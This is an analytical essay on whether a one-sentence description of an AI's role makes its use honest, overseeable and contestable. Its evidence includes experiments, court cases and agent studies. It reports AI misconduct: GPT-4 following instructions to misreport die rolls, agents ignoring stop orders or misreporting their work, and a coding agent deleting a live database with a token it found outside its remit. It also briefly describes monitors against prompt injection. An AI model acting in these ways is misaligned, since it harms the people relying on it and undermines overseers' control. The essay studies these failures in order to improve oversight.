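The 15 percent figure is close to chance. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people choosing at random would have picked it. But random choice would also have put only one person in seven at maximum profit, and according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of those who cheated in this group did so to the fullest extent. The overall pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

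Köbis and colleagues think people were avoiding moral discomfort. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write an instruction such as "when the die shows one, report six", which is hard to see as anything but a lie. With the dial, she could ask for profit and let the program produce the false reports. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't show that moral discomfort caused them. They asked participants about their moral emotions, and the answers were inconclusive. Some people may have thought "maximize profit" was a fair setting to choose because the game offered it.

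A housing manager who would never write "the AI turns away people who are entitled to help" might still tell a system to cut spending by 10 percent without asking how. If she had to describe the system's role in one sentence, she would first need to find out how it would save the money. If it would do so by turning away people who are entitled to help, she would have to say so, drop the plan or knowingly lie.

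Even among participants who wrote explicit rules, a quarter told the program to cheat, about five times the share who cheated when reporting for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this difference.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, which is closer to writing a role sentence. The writers classified 25 percent of their instructions as asking for cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Outside readers judged 40 percent dishonest, mainly because they saw more partial cheating. The writers may have judged themselves generously, or the readers may have misunderstood innocent wording. Either way, the gap is another reason to try a role sentence on someone who didn't write it.

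The participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, people told AI agents to declare 83 percent of their income on average, and human agents 85 percent. Vague instructions seem to have mattered more than whether the agent was a machine.

When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 93 percent. The researchers then tried adding warnings. For the three other models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. That favours stating a role's limit in specific terms, such as "never changes an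 income figure", over asking the AI to act responsibly. Newer models may refuse more often.

These experiments differ from the one-sentence test. Participants did not write role sentences, and none could gain more than 60 cents by cheating on the die rolls. They also instructed an agent in private, whereas colleagues and applicants would read a role sentence. Having readers could make a manager more honest, or it could lead her to choose a verb that understates the AI's role.

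### Advice that decides

A role sentence can also become false as the work changes. Suppose the housing office buys an AI as "decision support" and writes in good faith, "The AI recommends a decision on each claim, and the caseworker decides." Then the queue grows, the recommendations are usually right, and the caseworkers start accepting all of them. The AI is now deciding the claims, though its role on paper is still to advise.

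*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, concerned a gap of this kind. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the details secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

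The answer mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data-protection law. With some exceptions, it bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If SCHUFA only advised, its scoring would fall outside the article, leaving a gap in the person's protection. The lender couldn't fill that gap, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

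The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise get round the law by treating the score as a mere preparatory step.

The housing office would have to choose between "sorts" and "decides" in the same way. But the judges relied on the German court's description of the banks' reliance rather than measuring it, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out. They also set no figure for "strongly". And a bank might agree with nearly every poor score because its own staff, looking carefully, would have refused the same people.

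### How often people overrule a machine

Official figures on how often people overrule a computer are rare, but Poland produced some. From 2014, its job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The computer's answer was therefore final for nearly everyone, even though clerks officially made the decision.

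A low rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking, because it also depends on how often the machine is wrong. The relationship is:

overruling rate = e × c + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrules, and m is the share of correct outputs that she overrules.

Suppose one office's AI is wrong 1 percent of the time and its caseworkers catch 90 percent of the errors. Another office's AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and its caseworkers catch only 10 percent. If both groups also overrule 1 percent of correct outputs, each office overrules 1.9 percent of all outputs. But in every 1,000 cases, the first office misses one error and the second misses 90.

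It is therefore more useful to know what people do when the machine is wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to go along with it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced still chose the right category only about 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

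Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) had doctors in Pakistan diagnose a set of cases with advice from an AI. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had none.

Some reviewers do exercise judgement. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. The call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about each family and used it. So "decision support" can be an honest description, depending on what the reviewers know and how much time they have.

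Reviewers may also have sensible reasons to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against what she personally gains from it. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can check may lead one to verify the AI's output and the other to stop. Neither has to be biased for this to happen, because the employer bears consequences that the worker doesn't. A caseworker with a target of 60 claims a day and no penalty for missed errors is in much the same position. Telling her to be more careful probably won't make "the caseworker decides" true if her targets stay the same.

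### A disputed insurance algorithm

A lawsuit in Minnesota is largely about whether a company told the truth about who makes its decisions. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the US government's health insurance, mainly for older people. Its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company, alleging that a program called nH Predict was making those decisions instead. The program estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

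The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but it allowed the contract claims to proceed. Its *Order* (2026), which settled a dispute over evidence in March, describes the remaining question as whether UnitedHealth complied with its own statement about who would decide.

The patients say that the program took the place of doctors. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If so, staff would have had little room to disagree with the program. The patients also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members wouldn't have paid the same premiums had they known how the company was using nH Predict.

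UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. It says care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only doctors can refuse it, after reviewing the individual case and without relying on the program. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, likewise called the program "a guide" in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

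Some of the figures people cite are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the court's order, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and the program it runs, nH Predict. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the program may not have caused the rise. The "90% error rate" attributed to the program comes from the patients' complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were overturned. Few patients appeal, and those with strong cases may be more likely to, so we can't infer from it what share of all denials were wrong.

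UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as "a guide" is incomplete even by the company's own account. The company says care coordinators also use the program to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the coordinator has the final say on the schedule. The program can therefore influence when a patient's cover comes up for review, even if a doctor always decides whether to end it. A fuller one-sentence description of its role, using only the company's claims, would be: "nH Predict estimates how long each patient will stay, care coordinators use the estimate to plan the discharge and schedule reviews, and a doctor makes and is responsible for any decision to refuse cover."

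In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose and use, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers staff pay and performance reviews, the company's internal AI review board, and practices from before UnitedHealth adopted the program. The judge didn't require the source code, the data or the program's rules, because they weren't relevant to the contract claims. Knowing what staff did may be more useful than knowing how the software works when checking whether a company has described an AI's role truthfully.

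The order did not settle whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In August 2026 the two sides had yet to argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of other members. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, was still covering the case as ongoing at the end of September in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

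### Calling an AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their company listed AI agents on its chart. These agents can have quite precise roles. In one of the paper's examples, an agent called Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders and prepares payments, but can't release money without a manager's approval.

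To test whether the label affects checking, the researchers gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers got budgets, and human resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had drafted them. The documents were the same in every group. The analysis covers 813 managers.

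Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no detectable effect on the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose own companies already had AI agents on the chart:

- Their accuracy score, which combines how many errors they caught with how many of their corrections were right, was about 16 percent lower than with the AI tool label.
- The share who asked for another reviewer, when doing so could cost them money, rose from 50 to about 72 percent.
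- When they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI system about 8 more.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as someone else's. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers her colleagues say "Kevin made a mistake" when an agent named Kevin gets something wrong. But software can't take on the responsibility that managers give up.

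The evidence is weaker than some accounts imply. The affected group was less than a quarter of the sample, probably around 60 managers for each label. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its statistical support for the shift in responsibility is weak. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), an article by members of the same team, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors but omits that this happened only in the affected group.

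The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the software and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had done the drafting. The AI employee group may have checked less because six months sounded like a good track record.

Managers who asked for another reviewer weren't necessarily avoiding work. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting one if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and managers in companies with AI agents on the org chart typically had. These managers' requests matched their actual performance better when the AI was labeled an employee than when it was labeled a tool.

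Still, the study points to a weakness in role sentences that describe only the work. "Our AI employee prepares the invoices for payment" has a reasonable verb and object, but it can lead people to think that the AI is responsible for the result. In an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles recommended that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. The fifth part of the role sentence names this person. The experiment didn't test whether naming someone would have restored the managers' attention.

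### Comparing the verb with the records

Anyone with access to an office's records can check whether its one-sentence description of the AI's role is true. They can compare the verb in that sentence with who changed what in a few dozen recent cases.

| Verb | What to compare | Sign that the verb is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The AI's recommendation and the person's decision | People follow it even when it is plainly mistaken |
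| Drafts | The AI's draft and the version that went out | The two are nearly always identical, and staff had the draft open for only a few seconds |
| Sorts | The AI's ranking and the cases that people opened | Nobody ever opens the cases at the bottom |
| Decides | The AI's decisions and any later changes | Staff regularly redo its decisions before they take effect |
| Acts | The list of permitted actions and the system's activity log | The log contains payments, messages or edits that the sentence doesn't mention |

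Suppose the housing office is checking its sentence about decision letters, which says that the AI drafts each letter and the caseworker corrects it, sends it and answers for it. A team leader picks 50 letters at random and finds that the caseworkers changed none of them. They could still be changing up to about 6 percent of all letters because, as a rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in n random cases could have a true rate as high as about 3/n. With 300 unchanged letters, the upper limit would fall to 1 percent.

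The drafts might also have been perfect. To find out, the team leader can compare the letters with the notes, or plant mistakes in a few drafts and see whether the caseworkers correct them. She should tell staff that she runs such tests and make sure that no letter with a planted mistake reaches an applicant. She shouldn't expect the caseworkers to catch every mistake. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, even the managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught only 41 percent of the errors, although they were short of time.

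Records of the changes caseworkers make may not show whether they are under pressure to agree with the AI. If they have to explain every departure from its recommendation but never have to explain agreeing, they will probably agree more often. The team leader should also look at targets and performance reviews, as the Minnesota judge did. The office needs to keep the AI's original output too. If the system saves only the final letter, nobody can tell what the caseworker contributed, and the office has no evidence for the second half of its sentence.

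If the caseworkers are missing most of the mistakes, the managers can give them more time for each letter and repeat the check a month later. Until the results improve, the honest sentence is "The AI writes each applicant's decision letter from the caseworker's notes, and the caseworker, who is responsible for it, usually sends it without correcting it."

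## Whether a clear role makes an AI agent easier to oversee

The people who oversee an AI can compare its behaviour with a true sentence describing its role. Suppose a team leader at a housing-benefit office sees in the activity log that the letter-drafting AI has emailed an applicant to ask for a missing payslip. The email is polite and the payslip is missing, but the role sentence leaves sending to the caseworker, so the team leader pauses the system and finds out why it sent the email.

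### From the sentence to a stop

A one-sentence role description makes an agent easier to oversee only if it separates actions inside the role from actions outside it, which is hard when one agent does many things. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a human resources agent that explains the parental-leave policy, calculates whether an employee is eligible, suggests a plan and starts the leave request. A single verb such as "advises" would leave out half of these tasks, and a sentence broad enough to cover them all would exclude almost no other actions.

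The overseer then has to see what the agent did and compare it with the sentence. She may see only the agent's own summary, which can be wrong, or she may have a full log and no time to read it. She may also be unsure whether an action falls within the agent's role, such as when the AI corrects an obvious typing error in the notes before drafting the letter.

When she does notice a mismatch, her question or order to stop has to come in time and work. She can't take back an email once it has gone out, and agents don't always respect a stop. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as colleagues in an organisation, 198 failed checks were in a category for agents that misjudged the scope of a hold, stop or instruction. Another 271 involved agents that knew the rule, or knew whose decision it was, but gave in to a manager or colleague.

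Even if every step works, the overseer catches only actions outside the role. An AI that copies an applicant's savings wrongly into a letter is still acting within its role, so the team leader will find the mistake only by reading the notes.

Nobody appears to have tested role sentences directly. In a direct test, researchers would give some overseers a precise role sentence and others a vague one, then have both groups watch the same agent. They would count the planted breaches each group caught and the false alarms it raised. The closest published experiment, by Wiles and colleagues, varied the AI's label but not how precisely the managers understood its task. Other research covers parts of the process, including the failures users notice and the permissions that determine what an agent can do.

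### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used an AI model to find accounts of agents that had handled a task in ways the user didn't expect, and to sort these into 23 kinds of failure. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers didn't consider role sentences, so the last column below is an inference from their definitions.

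| Reported failure | Share of reports | Would a role sentence help to expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | No |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Only if the sentence includes the instruction |
| Departing from the expected plan | 11.5% | Rarely, because a plan is mostly about method |
| Misreporting what it had done | 10.3% | No, and the false report may hide other failures |
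| Taking on work outside the task | 7.5% | Yes |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | Yes, if the sentence says when to ask |
| Acting outside its assigned role | 0.8% | Yes |

Very few of the reports involve an agent acting outside its role, and Cemri and colleagues found a similarly small share of role failures in teams of agents. But the definition covers only an agent that acts in the wrong capacity, such as by rewriting a document when its user wanted only recommendations. An agent that does extra work in the right capacity is counted as going outside the task instead. A role sentence with a clear limit would rule out both kinds of behavior, which together make up 8.3 percent of the reports.

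These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People whose agents work well have little reason to post, and nobody posts about a failure they haven't noticed. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced agent users and found no relationship between how common a failure was on Reddit and how many of these users had encountered it.

The same caution applies to the trend. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 percent of reports in January 2025 to 21 percent in June 2026. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other complaints grew. For example, if complaints about instructions stayed at 31 while all others rose from 69 to 117, the share would drop to 21 percent without any improvement. Complaints about agents wasting time and money did make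 up a growing share of reports over the period.

In the survey, participants read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. If the participants are right, an overseer is least likely to notice the most serious failures, and a clear sentence describing the agent's role can't help her with actions she never sees.

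However, the survey measured participants' expectations and didn't test whether they would have missed these failures. Participants may also have judged some failures more serious because those failures were hidden. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, but this is partly because people can't report experiencing a failure they never noticed.

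### Competent work that nobody authorised

An overseer may object to something the AI did well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose users Ma and colleagues studied. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor.

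On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. At the end of the study, 15 students asked for better previews of what the agent was about to do, and 13 asked for stronger requests for confirmation.

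The students' task was to "draft and send" an email, so the agent did what they asked. One student acknowledged this but still thought a person should review an email before it goes out. The role sentence "the AI drafts and sends the email" would have been honest and clear, but it wouldn't have prevented the regret. The students wanted a limit that the instructions didn't contain, and some of them may have realised this only after the agent sent the email. A delegator can look for such limits in advance by reading her role sentence and imagining that the AI has just done everything it allows.

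In another task, the agent drew up a two-day schedule and also saved it as a file. This surprised eight of the students, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned saving it. A role description such as "the AI suggests a schedule" would have helped students recognize that saving a file went beyond the agent's role, but only if they looked in the folder.

The study has several weaknesses. The students all did the tasks in the same order and knew that the email would go to a test account. The version of OpenClaw they used sends messages without showing them to the user first, which not every agent does. The students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of their unease may have been about quality.

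### Reviewing an agent's plan

A plan contains far more detail than a role sentence, so it might guide an overseer better. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action along the way, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

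The researchers counted a participant's trust as well placed if she trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, trust was well placed about half the time. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored about half. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants did something close to this. When the original plan was correct, between 75 and 97 percent of participants placed their trust well, compared with between 3 and 27 percent when it was flawed.

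Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because people damaged good ones more than they repaired bad ones. In an alarm-setting task where the original plan was correct, the agent got the right result for 89 to 95 percent of people who left the plan alone and 75 to 82 percent of those who could edit it.

Editing did help with one of the flawed plans. The user wanted two currency trades, but the plan put both into a single step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never completed the task without editing, but succeeded for 10 to 13 percent of participants when they could edit the plan. Few participants fixed the fault, even though their training had covered it. It resembles the second verb that Stevens and colleagues told programmers to look for.

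Supervising the agent's actions helped on a task about planning a trip to Japan, where it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3 to 6 percent without supervision and 22 or 23 percent with it. But across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and both took more effort. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

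*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first, participants relied on the agent's ordinary log of its steps and missed small but important errors. Ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from aquarium passes ended with the wrong answer. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket contained two.

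The researchers then compared different summaries of finished work. Participants found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. For the last study, the researchers built a display of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

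Each study had only 12 participants, so these figures are rough. The last display is probably the closest this research comes to a role sentence, because it gave people a standard to compare the work with. It seems to have helped them find mistakes sooner but not find more of them, and it may have reassured them when they should have kept looking. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A role sentence such as "The AI drafts and the caseworker corrects" might reassure people in the same way, because it also describes a process that sounds reasonable.

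People can oversee an AI agent actively and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised AI agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

All three papers are about errors in the work, which a role sentence is unlikely to reveal. Breaches of a role may be easier to catch, because each limit in the sentence suggests a specific check. If the role says the AI doesn't send letters, its outbox should be empty, which a team leader can check in a few seconds. This is only reasoning, and an experiment on breaches could prove it wrong.

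### Clear roles for human workers

Psychologists have for decades studied a related problem in human workers called role ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what their job requires and how much authority they have. Travis Tubre and Judith Collins (2000) combined earlier studies covering more than 11,000 workers and found a correlation of about −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. Simona Gilboa and colleagues (2008) compared several sources of stress at work and found role ambiguity among those most strongly linked to poor performance.

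A correlation of −0.21 is modest. Squared, it means that role ambiguity accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation also doesn't show that clear roles make people work better, because managers may explain more to the employees they already rate highly, and people who are good at their jobs may find it easier to work out what the job is. Some of the link may also come from the strain of not knowing what one's boss wants, which may have no equivalent in an AI agent.

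This research also measures how well workers understand their own roles, whereas the one-sentence test is meant to help the supervisor. A caseworker may know exactly what to do while her team leader has no idea. The findings mildly support giving an AI agent clear instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether those instructions make it easier to supervise.

### Letting software make the comparison

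People get bored reading logs, so software might be better at comparing behaviour with a description. Alessandra Gorla and colleagues tried this with phone apps in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014). Their program, CHABADA, grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics in their app-store descriptions, such as weather or travel. It then flagged apps that used sensitive functions unusual for their group. For example, it is normal for a weather app to check the phone's location but suspicious for it to send text messages.

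CHABADA flagged about 56 percent of a set of malicious apps without any information about earlier malware. It also flagged about 16 percent of harmless apps. If 10 out of 1,000 apps were malicious, it would catch five or six of them and raise about 158 false alarms. An overseer who had to investigate every alarm might soon start ignoring them.

The method also tests only whether an app behaves like others with similar descriptions, not whether its description is true. If every letter-drafting AI on the market kept copies of caseworkers' notes, none of them would stand out.

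The checker that Shi and colleagues used on tool descriptions needs access to the code, which an office that rents its AI from a supplier rarely has. *The Task Shield* (2025), by Feiran Jia and colleagues, describes a system that instead monitors an agent's actions directly while the agent is working. An AI model checks whether each action serves the task that the user set, and the system intervenes if it doesn't. The aim is to protect agents from attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, these attacks succeeded about 2 percent of the time, and the agent still completed about 70 percent of its tasks.

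An action can serve the task and still fall outside the role. For example, the housing office's AI emails an applicant about a missing payslip because it needs the payslip for the letter. A checker for the one-sentence test would need to determine whether the AI is authorized to take a step, as well as whether the step is useful.

### A routine task and a powerful token

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

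The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

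The next morning, customers came to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. Railway recovered the data a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees on the main points, that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that the token gave it access to the whole account. The two companies, each with a commercial reason to blame the other, disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that every Railway token effectively gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

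PocketOS could have written an honest role sentence that morning, such as "The agent fixes routine problems in the staging environment, and the engineering team answers for its changes." Anyone who read it would have known that deleting the live database was outside the role. But the sentence would have made no difference, because the token allowed the deletion and nine seconds was too short for a person to check the agent's action against its role. Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer when the deletion happened.

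The agent also had a set of written safety rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't strictly cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An AI's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits the facts that both companies report.

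Crane concluded that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing". He also described an earlier incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent, which had a clerical job, also destroyed a year of lecture notes. A few cases can't show how common such accidents are, but they show that a modest assignment doesn't limit what an agent with broad permissions can do.

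The gap between a description and a set of permissions can be written simply. Let R be the actions that the role sentence allows, and P the actions that the software's permissions allow. An overseer has to watch for the actions in

P \ R

which means everything in P that isn't in R. For the PocketOS agent, this included deleting the company's database. If the housing office's AI drafts letters from an account that can also send email and edit case files, P \ R includes sending and editing. Once the managers remove those two permissions, the AI can't do either, however badly it interprets its instructions, and the team leader has less to watch.

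P \ R is rarely empty, because permissions are less precise than a sentence describing a role. Software can enforce a limit of £150 a week but can't enforce "clearly within the rules", and an AI that can save a draft can save it in the wrong applicant's file. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes can restrict a program to one project and one environment. A staging-only token should have protected the live database, but it might still have let an agent that was only meant to manage domains delete the test data.

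Tight permissions can cause problems if they block actions that the role includes. The PocketOS agent started looking for a token because its credentials didn't work. An office that restricts an AI should therefore also keep other passwords and tokens out of its reach, and tell it to stop and report when it can't continue.

In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a failure most often said they would change the agent's instructions, although they were more likely to mention permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority. The role sentence is also useful for setting permissions. Before switching on the letter-drafting AI, the managers can list everything its account can do and ask the supplier to disable whatever "drafts the decision letter" doesn't require. If the supplier can't disable emails to applicants, for example, the managers can set an alert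 so that the team leader learns of one when it is sent instead of finding it in Tuesday's log.

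## Whether a clear role makes decisions easier to contest

A team leader who suspects a mistake can open the log, but the applicant who gets the letter usually can't. She depends on what the office chooses to tell her.

Suppose the housing-benefit office lets its AI refuse applicants without anyone reading their forms. A woman with £1,700 in savings applies for help with her rent. The AI misreads the figure as £17,000, over the office's £16,000 limit, and refuses her. Her letter reads, "After careful consideration, we are unable to award you housing benefit." A caseworker could fix the mistake in a minute, but the applicant doesn't know there is one.

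### What a refused applicant needs to know

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know that an AI took part, what it did, what the decision was based on, who can change it, and how long she has to ask. The benefits office could include its one-sentence description of the AI's role in the refusal letter: "The AI refuses applicants it judges ineligible without anyone reading their forms, and the head of benefits answers for the refusals."

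| What she needs to know | Is it in the role sentence? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI took part | Yes | Nothing |
| What it did | Yes | Nothing |
| What the decision rested on | No | The £17,000 figure and the £16,000 limit |
| Who can change it | Partly | Whether the head of benefits reviews refusals herself, and how to reach her |
| By when she has to ask | No | The deadline |

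The contact details and the deadline are easy to supply because they can be the same on every letter. The basis for the decision differs for each applicant, and it is what she needs most. If the letter had included the £17,000 figure, she could have sent a bank statement and probably won, even without knowing that an AI was involved.

Once she knows from the role sentence that nobody has read her form, she also has a good reason to ask for a person to read it, and that person would probably notice the £1,700. This helps less when the mistake isn't visible on the form. If the AI had refused her because it had classified her tenancy as fake, a caseworker reading the same form might agree. She would need to know the tenancy was the problem before she could think to send her rent receipts.

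Some people object to how an organisation makes its decisions, whatever the result. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people also need to know why an organisation built and used a system. An applicant might accept the savings limit but think it wrong for software to refuse an application that no person has read. The role sentence contains most of what she needs to make that complaint.

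### A legal right to know the AI's role

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a role sentence. It gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main points of a decision about them and of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The organisation that uses the AI must provide these explanations. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

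The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person thinks have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

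The invented office pays in pounds, but the Act would apply to a similar office in Dublin. An AI that refuses applicants there would almost certainly be on the Act's list. An AI that drafts letters after a caseworker has decided probably wouldn't be on it, and the applicant would then have no right to an explanation of the AI's role. As with California's notice rules, an organisation can therefore gain by describing its AI with a weaker verb, such as "drafts" instead of "refuses".

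The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), that right doesn't apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI's recommendation, unless the employee just rubber-stamps it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover this case because it requires only that the decision be based on the AI's output, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Roughly, an applicant would rely on the GDPR if the AI decides and on Article 86 if it advises, so an honest description of the AI's role would help her choose between them. After the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR can also cover a score that a lender follows closely.

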